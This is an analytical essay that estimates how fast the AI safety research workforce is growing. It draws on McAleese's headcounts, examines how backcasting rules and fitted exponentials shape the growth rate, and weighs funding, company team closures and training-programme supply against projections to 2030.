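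Author counts also depend on how many papers someone must have written to be included. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in safety and ethics research. It keeps only people with at least two papers in its set, which leaves 4,564 people, or 22 percent of the total. Including people with a single paper would raise the count to about 20,700, four and a half times as many, and neither count measures how many hours anyone spent on safety.

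Author counts can help interpret the growth in papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to an increase in active authors, with a modest rise in output per author between 2022 and 2025. If safety research follows the same pattern, most of its additional papers also come from additional authors. But a new safety author may already have been working in another part of AI, and may still spend most of the week on other projects.

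### The argument from upward revisions

A LessWrong commenter also argued that McAleese is undercounting, noting that his estimates for past years had all gone up. The 2022 dataset gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 dataset gave more than 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who have already been in the field for years, which would mean his current list is missing people too. Extrapolating from the past revisions, the commenter thought he was probably undercounting by 50 to 100 percent.

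McAleese replied that he had added more organisations, which would raise many of the estimates, and had changed his estimates for past years to assume constant size instead of straight-line growth.

The table below separates these effects by applying the old method to the new data, on the assumption that organisations that have closed reached their listed size in their final year.

| Year | 2022 dataset | 2025 dataset, straight-line growth | 2025 dataset, constant size |
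|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 25 | about 26 | 108 |
| 2022 | 277 | about 130 | 386 |

For 2016, the two datasets give almost the same result when the method is the same, so the revision that prompted the comment comes from the change of method. For 2022, the old method produces a downward revision because it counts no staff at organisations founded that year. Neither of McAleese's assumptions is realistic, but the pattern of upward revisions disappears when the method stays fixed.

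The commenter was still right that McAleese had missed people. If the older organisations missing from his 2022 list already had their present 151 people, his count missed people equal to 55 percent of its total. If they grew to that size in a straight line, it missed about 37 people, or 13 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, and is reduced somewhat because McAleese had already counted some of these people under "Other". So the omissions support an undercount of perhaps a quarter or a third. They would support one of 50 to 100 percent only if the 2025 search was worse than the 2022 one, and it was probably better.

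The other evidence could still bring the total into the commenter's range. An undercount of 50 percent means about 300 missing people. Correcting every university row by the same proportion as CHAI would add 100, Chinese groups might add 70, and a new "Other" row as large as the one in 2022 would add 80. Together these come to 250, or about 40 percent. Reaching 50 percent or more would also require counting some of Glass.ai's 288 extra people at the companies. All of these are generous guesses, and removing trainees and people counted twice would offset part of them. If the definition stays close to McAleese's, a total between 700 and 900 technical FTEs seems more likely than 604 or 1,200.

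### Whether twice as many researchers do twice as much

Catastrophe models depend on how much research people produce, which even a perfect headcount would not measure. McAleese first addressed this with Price's law, which holds that half of the work in a field comes from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 400 people, 20 would do half the work. If the field doubled to 800, about 28 would.

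The law describes how a field divides its output, so it doesn't determine the total without a further assumption. If each member of the top group produces a constant amount, total output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the field then raises output by about 41 percent, and quadrupling it doubles output. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, output would also grow exponentially, at half the continuous rate, not linearly as McAleese concluded. A field whose headcount grows 28 percent a year would raise its output by about 13 percent a year.

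A LessWrong reader called puffymist objected that Price's law fits the data poorly, citing a 1988 study by Nicholls. Nicholls tested the law on 50 datasets and found that the most productive group wrote well under half of the papers. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese thanked the reader and switched to Lotka's law, which gives the number of people who have published a given number of articles. In the formula Y = C/Xⁿ, Y is the number of authors with X articles, C is the number with one article, and n is a constant, usually about 2.

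McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum best. With C = 80, the formula gives 80 authors with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. Doubling C doubles the number of authors at every level of output, so the total number of posts doubles too.

But this result depends on his assumption that n stays the same as the field grows. If newcomers publish less than the people already there, n rises and output less than doubles. Lotka's law can't show that the mix of researchers will stay constant.

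Data on authors fit Lotka's law reasonably well. The law predicts that about 70 percent of authors will have exactly one article if the exponent n is 2.3, and about 78 percent if it is 2.7. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 78 percent of authors fell below the two-paper threshold. *Behind the Paper Explosion* provides better evidence on the effect of doubling the number of authors. It finds that the growth in computer science papers comes almost entirely from the growth in authors. Output per author has not fallen by about 29 percent with every doubling, as it would if output followed the square root of the number of authors.

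These figures count papers and posts, which are a poor measure of progress on alignment. McAleese noted that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress. Article counts also don't measure two benefits he thought a larger field could bring. More researchers would help if they could divide large problems into parts and work on them separately, and a larger field should contain more exceptionally talented people.

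New researchers also take time to become useful. Puffymist passed on another LessWrong author's suggestion that established researchers contribute far more insight than recent arrivals, so a year's output may depend on how many researchers there were several years earlier. With a three-year delay, output in 2025 would correspond to the 277 people in the field in 2022 instead of the 604 in the 2025 count, which would reduce the estimate of current output by more than half.

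## Turning headcounts into a growth rate

A projection multiplies the latest headcount by the same factor for each year until the arrival date, so an error in the growth rate compounds. The 604 technical FTEs of September 2025 would grow to about 1,300 in 2030 at 16 percent a year, or to about 2,200 at 30 percent. McAleese's data can support either rate, because he made only two counts and reconstructed the figures for all the other years.

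### Fitting an exponential curve

A field that grows by the same percentage every year follows the curve

N(t) = N₀(1 + g)^t

where N₀ is the headcount at the start, t is the number of years since then and g is the annual growth rate. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln N(t) = ln N₀ + rt, with slope r = ln(1 + g). An analyst with a headcount for each year can plot the logarithms, find the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points and read the growth rate off its slope. A slope of 0.19, for example, means growth of 21 percent a year and a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.19, or 3.6 years.

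If the field had N₁ people at one date and N₂ people T years later, its growth rate is r = ln(N₂/N₁)/T. This rate doesn't change if both counts omit the same share of researchers, but it does change if the counts have different errors, especially over a short interval. Suppose each count is typically off by 25 percent, independently of the other. Over three years, the typical error in r is then about 0.12, so if the measured rate is 30 percent a year, the true rate could easily be 15 or 45 percent.

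### How the backcast sets the rate

In 2022 McAleese found that the number of technical researchers had grown 28 percent a year since 2000 and the number of organisations 14 percent a year. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives rates of 21 percent for FTEs and 24 percent for organisations. The differences may partly reflect a change in method, because he fitted all of these curves to backcasts, and between the two posts he switched from assuming that organisations grew linearly to assuming that their size stayed constant.

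Rebuilding the yearly figures from the corrected 2025 table shows how much the rule matters. Under the constant-size rule, a line fitted to the logarithms of the figures for 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21 percent a year for FTEs and 24 percent for organisations, which matches McAleese's results. Under the straight-line rule, the same table gives 31 percent for FTEs.

| Year | FTEs if each organisation kept a constant size | FTEs if each organisation grew in a straight line |
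|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 7 |
| 2015 | 56 | 22 |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 |
| 2023 | 522 | 218 |
| 2024 | 605 | 372 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Fitted growth rate | 21% a year | 31% a year |

The constant-size rule counts each organisation at its current size from its founding year, which raises the early headcounts and lowers the growth rate. An organisation that grew from 5 people to 50 is counted as 50 throughout, so its hiring adds nothing to the measured growth of the field. The 21 percent therefore measures how fast people founded organisations, weighted by their current size.

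McAleese's count of 277 in 2022 falls between the two backcasts for that year, so neither fitted rate is reliable.

The fitting method matters too, though less. Fitting the exponential curve to the headcounts instead of their logarithms gives 25 percent a year for the constant-size data, because the large recent numbers then count for more. Both fits look better than the evidence justifies. Each year's total includes nearly everybody from the previous year's, so the sixteen points are far from independent, and almost any list of organisations with founding dates would produce a smooth rising curve.

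The growth rate for non-technical work has a different problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that a linear model fits this part of the field well and puts growth at about 30 percent a year, but a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. The 30 percent matches the compound growth from the first data point, 10 governance staff at DeepMind in 2010, to the last, 489 people in 2025. The 2010 figure is not credible. The fitted line adds about 33 people a year, or 7 percent of the 2025 total. Extending the line to 2030 gives about 650 people, while applying 30 percent a year gives about 1,800.

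### Growth inside organisations

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024) reports that the company's main team working on existential risk grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 up to that point. When a reader asked for the team's size, the reply was that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundaries. These figures imply that the team had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. That range includes McAleese's 2022 estimate of 20 but is entirely below the 30 in his backcast for that year.

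DeepMind's team nearly doubled in about twenty months, but most organisations did not grow that fast. The 16 organisations on both of McAleese's lists together grew about 9 percent a year. If every organisation on the 2025 list that existed in 2022 had grown at that rate, and the three that have since closed had their listed size, the field would have had about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and grown 26 percent a year to reach 604 in 2025. This backcast seems better than either of McAleese's because it compares the same list of organisations at both dates, which the published figures do not. The assumption is still crude, since organisations founded in 2021 or 2022 probably grew faster than older ones, which would make the 2022 total smaller and the growth rate higher.

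Counting staff in dedicated teams is also becoming a less reliable way to measure growth. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that in 2024 their team did much of DeepMind's work on severe risks from its most advanced models, and that many teams across Google now share it. They give no headcount. A future count of their team alone would miss this growth, while a count of every team involved would show a jump that comes partly from the change in who is counted.

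### Which rates can be defended

The available counts and backcasts give growth rates between 16 and 65 percent a year. The last column of the table below projects the 2025 headcount of 604 forward five years at each rate.

| Evidence | Growth per year | Doubling time | Projected FTEs, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-size backcast, 2022 to 2025 | 16% | 4.6 years | 1,300 |
| Constant-size backcast, curve fitted to 2010 to 2025 | 21% | 3.6 years | 1,600 |
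| Same organisations, growing 9% a year inside, 2022 to 2025 | 26% | 3.0 years | 1,900 |
| McAleese's two counts, 277 and 604 | 30% | 2.7 years | 2,200 |
| Constant-size backcast, 2020 to 2025 | 31% | 2.5 years | 2,400 |
| *Vox*'s 50 in 2020 and McAleese's 604 in 2025 | 65% | 1.4 years | 7,300 |

The 65 percent rate is the weakest. It is calculated from a journalist's round number and the total of a long list of organisations. *Vox* and McAleese probably counted different sets of people. If *Vox*'s 50 were comparable with McAleese's counts, the field would have grown more than fivefold between 2020 and 2022 and then slowed abruptly to 30 percent a year.

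The 16 percent rate is close to a lower bound, because it assumes that every organisation in the 2022 count was already its 2025 size. (The uncorrected table gives 406 people for 2022 and 15 percent a year.) The 30 percent rate (31 percent with the uncorrected 2025 count of 620) has the advantage that McAleese made both counts himself, three years apart and by similar methods. This rate is probably somewhat high because his second list was more thorough, although he also dropped the row for independent researchers, which pushes the rate down.

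For a projection that starts in 2025, a growth rate between 20 and 30 percent is defensible, with about 25 percent as the central estimate. The 31 percent rate for 2020 to 2025 is weak evidence of later growth because it depends on a reconstructed 2020 headcount and reflects a burst of new organisations in 2021 and 2022.

*AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, a November 2025 post by someone who helped to build the training programme MATS, gives a figure in the same range: "deployed research talent" is growing 1.25-fold a year. Applications to be a MATS fellow are growing 1.8-fold and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold. The post doesn't explain how it arrived at 1.25, and it links to McAleese's analysis, so the two estimates may not be independent. Its author wants the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, which would take growth of 33 to 78 percent a year. At 25 percent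 a year, the field would grow about sixfold in that time.

### The 2022 forecast against the 2025 count

McAleese's 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 604, an error he put at about 20 percent. The field seems to have grown faster than he forecast.

Most of the error, however, comes from the curve's starting point. Dividing 484 by three years of 28 percent growth gives 231 people in 2022, but McAleese counted 277 that year. The list behind the curve adds up to 237. He had raised his count in response to readers' comments but apparently didn't refit the curve. Applying 28 percent annual growth to 277 gives 581 for 2025, 4 percent below his count for that year.

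That close match is weak evidence for the 28 percent, because the second list covers more of the field. Excluding the 151 people at older organisations missing from the first list leaves a 2025 total of 453, or growth of 18 percent a year. Adding back 80 independent researchers, assuming their number hasn't changed, gives 533, or 24 percent a year. This adjustment is still inexact because the two groups overlap. The forecast was right that the field would roughly double in three years, but the test isn't precise enough to distinguish growth of 20 percent a year from growth of 30 percent.

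McAleese gave two dates in the same post for when the field would reach 1,000 technical researchers. His curve reaches that number by 2028, but in his conclusion he wrote that the field would grow from about 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which takes growth of only 16 percent a year. At his fitted rate of 28 percent, 300 people would pass 1,000 in 2027 and reach about 2,200 by 2030. He may have chosen the later date out of caution, since he expected growth of "about 10-30% per year" to continue, but it doesn't follow from his fitted rate.

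Starting from 604 people in September 2025, the field would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2028 if it grew 21 percent a year, and in the summer of 2027 if it grew 30 percent a year. The date also depends on how the field is defined. If it already had 700 to 900 technical FTEs in 2025, as the evidence on missing researchers suggests, it would reach 1,000 between early 2026 and the spring of 2027 at 26 percent annual growth.

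### Whether growth is slowing

A reader on the EA Forum asked McAleese how confident he was in the exponential, since the last point made the graphs of organisations and FTEs look more like S-curves. An S-curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off at some limit K. In the standard form, the logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where N is the field's current size, so it falls to half its original value by the time the field reaches half its final size. If 604 people were half the field's final size, the field would level off at about 1,200, and the exponential projections for 2030 would be much too high.

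McAleese replied that the graph flattens only because he made it in September 2025, so it leaves out organisations founded later that year. That explains only part of the flattening. In the corrected table, organisations founded in 2021 have 110 people, those founded in 2022 have 122 and those founded in 2023 have 136. The number falls to 83 for 2024, which was a complete year, and to 24 for 2025, or about 32 when scaled up to a full year.

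But young organisations also look small because they haven't had time to hire and searches tend to miss them. Organisations founded in 2022 had 40 people in the 2022 list and 122 in the 2025 list. The groups founded in 2024 and 2025 may well look much larger in a count made in 2028. The number of new organisations didn't fall in 2024 either, as the table has 15 founded that year, more than in any other year.

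The backcast rule affects how growth varies from year to year as well as the average growth rate. With constant sizes, yearly growth falls from 71 percent in 2021 to 35 percent in 2023 and zero in 2025. With straight-line growth, it stays between 63 and 71 percent in each of the last three years. The same present-day staff numbers can therefore imply that the field has stopped growing or that it is growing rapidly. Two real counts can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because they give only an average rate for the whole interval. Detecting a change in the rate would take at least a third count, made with the same definition as one of the others.

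### Growth in capabilities staff

Some catastrophe models compare safety work with work on making AI more powerful, so they also need the growth rate of capabilities staff. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the number of capabilities researchers was growing 30 to 40 percent a year, somewhat faster than safety. The commenter cited a passage saying that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Tripling in four years is 32 percent a year and doubling every two years is 41 percent, which roughly matches the commenter's range, but OpenAI's growth works out to 78 percent a year.

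Other figures for the leading companies are higher. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post that fits exponential curves to published and commercial staff estimates, found that staff numbers were growing 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Data from Epoch AI, which collects company announcements and press reports, give rates of 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770.

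The counts behind these rates are unreliable in the same way as the safety headcounts. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in 2025, based mostly on estimates from market research firms that don't publish their methods. In March 2026, Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported about 4,500 employees and a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI probably didn't shrink by 40 percent in between. But even the lower count means that OpenAI grew more than 2-fold a year on average from February 2023, when it had 375 people, to March 2026, so the fitted rate is more reliable than the headcount.

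These counts include all employees, and a growing share of new hires work in sales. Epoch AI analyzed job openings and found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. This has a modest effect on the growth rate. If a company with 18 percent of its staff in sales doubled in size and put 28 percent of the new hires into sales, its non-sales staff would still grow by 88 percent. Many non-sales staff work on products or in support roles, and no company publishes the growth of its research staff separately.

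At DeepMind, at least, safety staff seem to have kept pace with the company as a whole, though the comparison is rough. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates from sparse data that DeepMind's total staff grew about 40 percent a year. Its safety team grew 39 percent in 2023 and faster in 2024.

Safety research is growing much faster than the rest of AI when measured by papers, but much more slowly when measured by staff at the leading companies. AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to over 242,000 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). That is 9 percent a year, much slower than a doubling every two years, though the total includes a lot of work that applies AI to other subjects. At the ten conferences in Silva's study, accepted papers of all kinds grew about 24 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, while safety papers roughly doubled every year.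 The staff figures are the better guide for a catastrophe model, because a few companies build the most capable systems and because paper counts probably exaggerate the growth in the number of safety researchers.

If capabilities staff at those companies double every year while the safety field grows 26 percent, the number of safety researchers per capabilities employee falls by 37 percent a year, to a quarter of its starting value after three years. The gap can't widen that fast for long, because capabilities staff can't keep doubling. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extends OpenAI's growth to 210,000 employees in July 2030 and to 32 billion in 2047, several times the number of people alive.

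## The money and hiring that drive the growth

The headcounts support a growth rate of roughly 25 percent a year, but the fitted rate does not explain why growth should continue. Researchers need salaries, computing power and supervisors, so a projection to 2030 assumes that funders will spend more every year and that organisations will find enough people to hire.

### What one researcher costs

Money and headcount are linked by an identity:

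FTEs = yearly spending / yearly cost per FTE

Headcount grows only if spending grows faster than the cost per FTE. If spending rises 25 percent in a year and the cost per FTE rises 10 percent, headcount rises about 14 percent.

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese put the cost of an employee at about twice their gross salary. Payroll taxes and benefits add about 30 percent, and offices, travel and computing make up the rest. He based this on the tax returns of two research nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where total expenses were 1.6 times wages, and Redwood Research, where they were 3.3 times wages. The MATS Residency, a post for researchers with their own safety agenda, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Doubling the midpoint of $220,000 gives $440,000 per FTE.

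The number of people a grant can support depends heavily on the multiplier. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. At $440,000 per FTE, $35 million a year pays for about 80 people. That number falls to 48 with Redwood's own multiplier of 3.3 and rises to 99 with the lower multiplier of 1.6.

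The cost per researcher is similar or higher at other employers. McAleese estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. His 2022 headcount included 65 technical researchers at those companies, which works out to about $490,000 per researcher. He thought his spending estimate was probably low because companies spend more on computing than nonprofits do.

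The UK's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, though the budget also pays for policy and operations staff. McAleese listed only 50 technical FTEs there in 2025. The institute may have grown since, or he may have missed half of its technical staff.

The 604 technical FTEs of 2025 cost about $270 million a year, at $440,000 each. Growth of 25 percent a year would triple their number to about 1,840 in 2030. If the cost per FTE also rose 10 percent a year, the total cost in 2030 would be about $1.3 billion, five times the 2025 figure.

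Costs will probably rise. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries. Its chief executive wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. He was considering raises for his own staff and expected to help other safety organisations pay more.

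### Philanthropy

Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. McAleese estimated that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, including about $46 million in 2023. The average over those seven years was $48 million a year, close to the 2023 amount. If its spending had grown 25 percent a year, the 2023 amount would have been nearly 1.8 times the average. The field grew during those years even though its main funder's spending did not grow steadily.

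Coefficient's giving then rose quickly. The table combines Coefficient's own figures with estimates from McAleese and from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that outsiders can correct and whose numbers are often best guesses. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
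| Coefficient, technical safety only | – | – | 46 | 157 | – |
| Coefficient, technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | – | – | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Coefficient, outsiders' estimates | – | 46 | 64 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 30 | 13 | 35 | 30 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | closed | – | – | – |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | about 30 | 60 | 350 |
| Macroscopic | – | – | – | 30 | 100 |
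| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 0 | 250 |

Coefficient gave $46 million, $64 million or $168 million in 2024, depending on which grants count. In 2025 its giving rose 3.4-fold for technical safety alone and 2.1-fold for the wider category. Outside estimates imply a sixfold increase, but they come from two people who counted different sets of grants.

These amounts are commitments, and many grants pay for several years of work. At $440,000 per FTE, the $157 million in 2025 commitments would fund 357 FTEs. If each grant covers two years, half of that money and half of the previous year's $46 million paid for work in 2025, enough for about 230 FTEs. A jump in commitments therefore raises headcount gradually.

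Coefficient Giving itself did not foresee how fast its giving would rise. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that would grow later. In a spring hiring notice, it expected to allocate around $1 billion across AI safety and biological risks. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone. The largest funder's expectations for a single year changed this much in six months, so its budget for 2030 can't be predicted with confidence.

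Forecasts from outside the funders were not much better. A reader of McAleese's overview projected $189 million of safety funding for 2024, or $139 million without the AI companies and a UK government taskforce. McAleese later added up the actual grants, leaving out the same sources, and got $111 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, more than halved its AI safety giving in 2024 and then nearly tripled it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals, spent about $4 million on AI safety in both 2023 and 2024. Its grants matter more for the headcount than the amount suggests, because its median AI safety grant was $25,000 and many of its recipients were independent researchers, who are missing from the 2025 count.

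The FTX Future Fund was the most abrupt case. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX set it up in February 2022 and went bankrupt that November. McAleese estimated that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August, about 70 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. At $440,000 per FTE, the $32 million would pay for about 73 researcher-years, in a field where he had just counted 277 people. Because of the bankruptcy, recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August.

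McAleese made his first count while the fund still existed and his second after other funders had replaced the lost funding, so a growth rate calculated from the two would not show any dip this shock caused in between.

The *Bulletin*'s estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals include some money twice, when one fund gives through another, and some money for policy, training or biosecurity. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), so adding its $30 million to their totals would count the same grants again.

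Even with a large discount, $1.8 billion a year is more than the $1.3 billion that the 25 percent projection would cost in 2030. Money was scarcer in late 2024, when *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* listed MATS among the organisations that could use more funds to host fellows. If philanthropy holds near its 2026 level, there will be enough money for the field to grow 25 percent a year until 2030.

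That condition matters because Coefficient provided almost three quarters of the 2025 total and will provide more than half of the 2026 total. The figures for two of the newer funders are also uncertain. The Longview figure is double what its website reported by June, and the OpenAI Foundation figure extrapolates from $130 million of announced grants. The foundation also spends on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

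### Governments

The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, the year McAleese's list gives for the founding of the AI Security Institute. The institute's 50 people, the result of one government's decision, account for about 4 percentage points of the measured growth rate. Without them, the list's technical total would have exactly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing 26 percent a year instead of 30.

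The AI Security Institute's funding for outside researchers has been less steady. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the institute's Alignment Project would have £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and the institute planned a second round for the summer. By August, it had closed applications and said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

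Two months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum after the budget speech. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. It would raise the yearly budget from £66 million to £106 million if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

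The American government's contribution in McAleese's overview is much smaller. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million a year on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that $20 million total. Universities also pay for safety research from their general budgets, through salaries and doctoral places that safety funders don't record. Britain set aside £117 million in 2022 for AI doctoral training, enough for at least 500 students, but trustworthy AI was one of several priority areas.

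### Safety teams at AI companies

Companies pay for their safety staff out of revenue and investment, so they can add or close a team without asking a funder. OpenAI has closed several. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, as *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports. Five months earlier, the company had announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the same problem.

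In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed the Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI confirmed the reassignment to TechCrunch (Ropek 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The effect on a count of researchers is unclear because the two outlets describe the team's work differently. TechCrunch quoted the company describing it as keeping AI systems safe and aligned with human values, while Platformer wrote that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AI benefit all of humanity, which sounds more like communication than technical research.

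In August 2026, OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which had examined models for catastrophic risks such as helping someone make biological weapons. The company gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The team's head had held the job only since February, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed in Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

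When a safety team is closed, its work may stop or continue under another name, and reports of the closure rarely make clear which. McAleese counted full-time safety teams, so he would probably drop a closed team even if all its members kept doing the same work. The effect on his total is small either way, since all 15 people he listed at OpenAI make up 2.5 percent of the total technical headcount, or about six weeks of growth at 25 percent a year. A reorganisation could change the count of 373 safety staff at four companies considerably more, because that count uses a much wider definition.

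People who leave a company don't necessarily leave the field. John Schulman, who led alignment at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to the start-up Thinking Machines six months later. The first move didn't change the size of the field, and the second did only if he stopped working on safety. Similarly, new nonprofits may hire people who already work on safety. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI Security Institute's page lists as the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient is also looking for people to found safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, and it thinks many suitable founders work at the leading AI companies. A count of organisations will include each new one as growth, even where the founders and first hires were already in the field.

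### How steps affect a fitted exponential

Funders add and withdraw money in large amounts at irregular times, while a fitted exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year. Suppose a field has 300 people in each of three yearly counts, then 600 in each of the next three because of a new funder. Fitting a line to the logarithms of those six counts gives a growth rate of about 20 percent a year. At that rate the field would grow 2.4-fold in the next five years, though it has grown only once, for a reason that may not recur.

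A sudden loss of researchers near the end of the data also distorts the estimated growth rate. If a field grows 25 percent a year and then loses a fifth of its people just before the last of six yearly counts, the fitted rate falls to 21 percent. With only two counts, three years apart, the same loss lowers it to 16 percent. If Coefficient pays for half of all researchers, cutting its grants by two fifths would be enough to cause a loss of this size.

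Step changes in funding matter less when there are many independent funders, because increases by some offset cuts by others. That was probably the case between 2022 and 2025, when the field lost the FTX money and gained the AI Security Institute. It is less true of 2026, when most of the expected increase in philanthropic funding comes from three funders.

### Training programmes and the shortage of senior researchers

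For most of the field's history, both money and trained people were scarce. MATS, the largest training programme for technical safety research, began as a student side project. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had 5 fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security.

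Fellows are cheap compared with staff. Each works with a mentor for 12 weeks and receives a stipend of $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing. At that rate a fellow would cost $169,000 for a full year, excluding housing, meals and the programme's own staff. Programmes like this can therefore add FTEs quickly at low cost, but the people they add are the least experienced in the field.

Research fellowships already appear to supply more than enough people for the field to grow 25 percent a year. A late April 2026 review of hiring evidence included a forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. If 80 percent stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people. Growing 25 percent a year from 604 technical FTEs requires only about 150 more people in the first year, plus replacements for those who leave.

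So most of these fellows can't be turning into new researchers of the kind McAleese counts. Some take more than one fellowship, some already worked in the field or are still students, and some take jobs in policy or operations. The 80 percent is also probably too high for the average programme, because MATS is unusually prestigious and the reviewer thought short or remote programmes might keep fewer of their graduates in the field. According to cleverhack's map, selective full-time programmes accept around 3 to 10 percent of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000.

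People who can supervise others are scarcer than people who need supervision. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations are extremely selective because they have too few experienced researchers. They look for people who can contribute without much supervision, and recent progress in AI has further increased demand for senior people. Research managers are particularly hard to find. Organisations also struggle to hire senior operations staff, and without a good head of operations they may be unable to add researchers even if they have the money. The evidence comes mostly from a few organisations, especially MATS, so it may not describe the whole field.

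A shortage of supervisors would limit the field's percentage growth. If a fifth of researchers can supervise and each takes on one new person a year, the field can grow 20 percent a year, however much money it has. Because a larger field can train more newcomers, this supports an exponential projection better than anything in the funding data. It also implies a ceiling on the growth rate, because faster growth leaves fewer experienced people to teach each newcomer. If nobody leaves, about half the people in a field growing 25 percent a year have at least three years' experience. At 65 percent a year, the highest of the measured rates, only 22 percent do, which leaves far fewer teachers per newcomer.

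Funders are also short of staff. One estimate in the review is that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Coefficient says that limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. In response, it has shortened its investigations, and most grants now need approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Faster approval gets money to organisations sooner, but it can't supply the senior researchers they need to spend it well.

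### Why the growth rate may depend on the arrival date

Growth in the alignment workforce probably depends partly on how close advanced AI appears to be, but most projections set the growth rate and the arrival date separately. In 2022 McAleese gave three reasons for expecting the field to keep growing: companies would earn more from AI and could fund more safety research, more people would take the risk seriously, and researchers would have systems to study that resembled the dangerous ones. All three depend on AI progress, so they support a growth rate that rises and falls with the pace of progress rather than a constant one.

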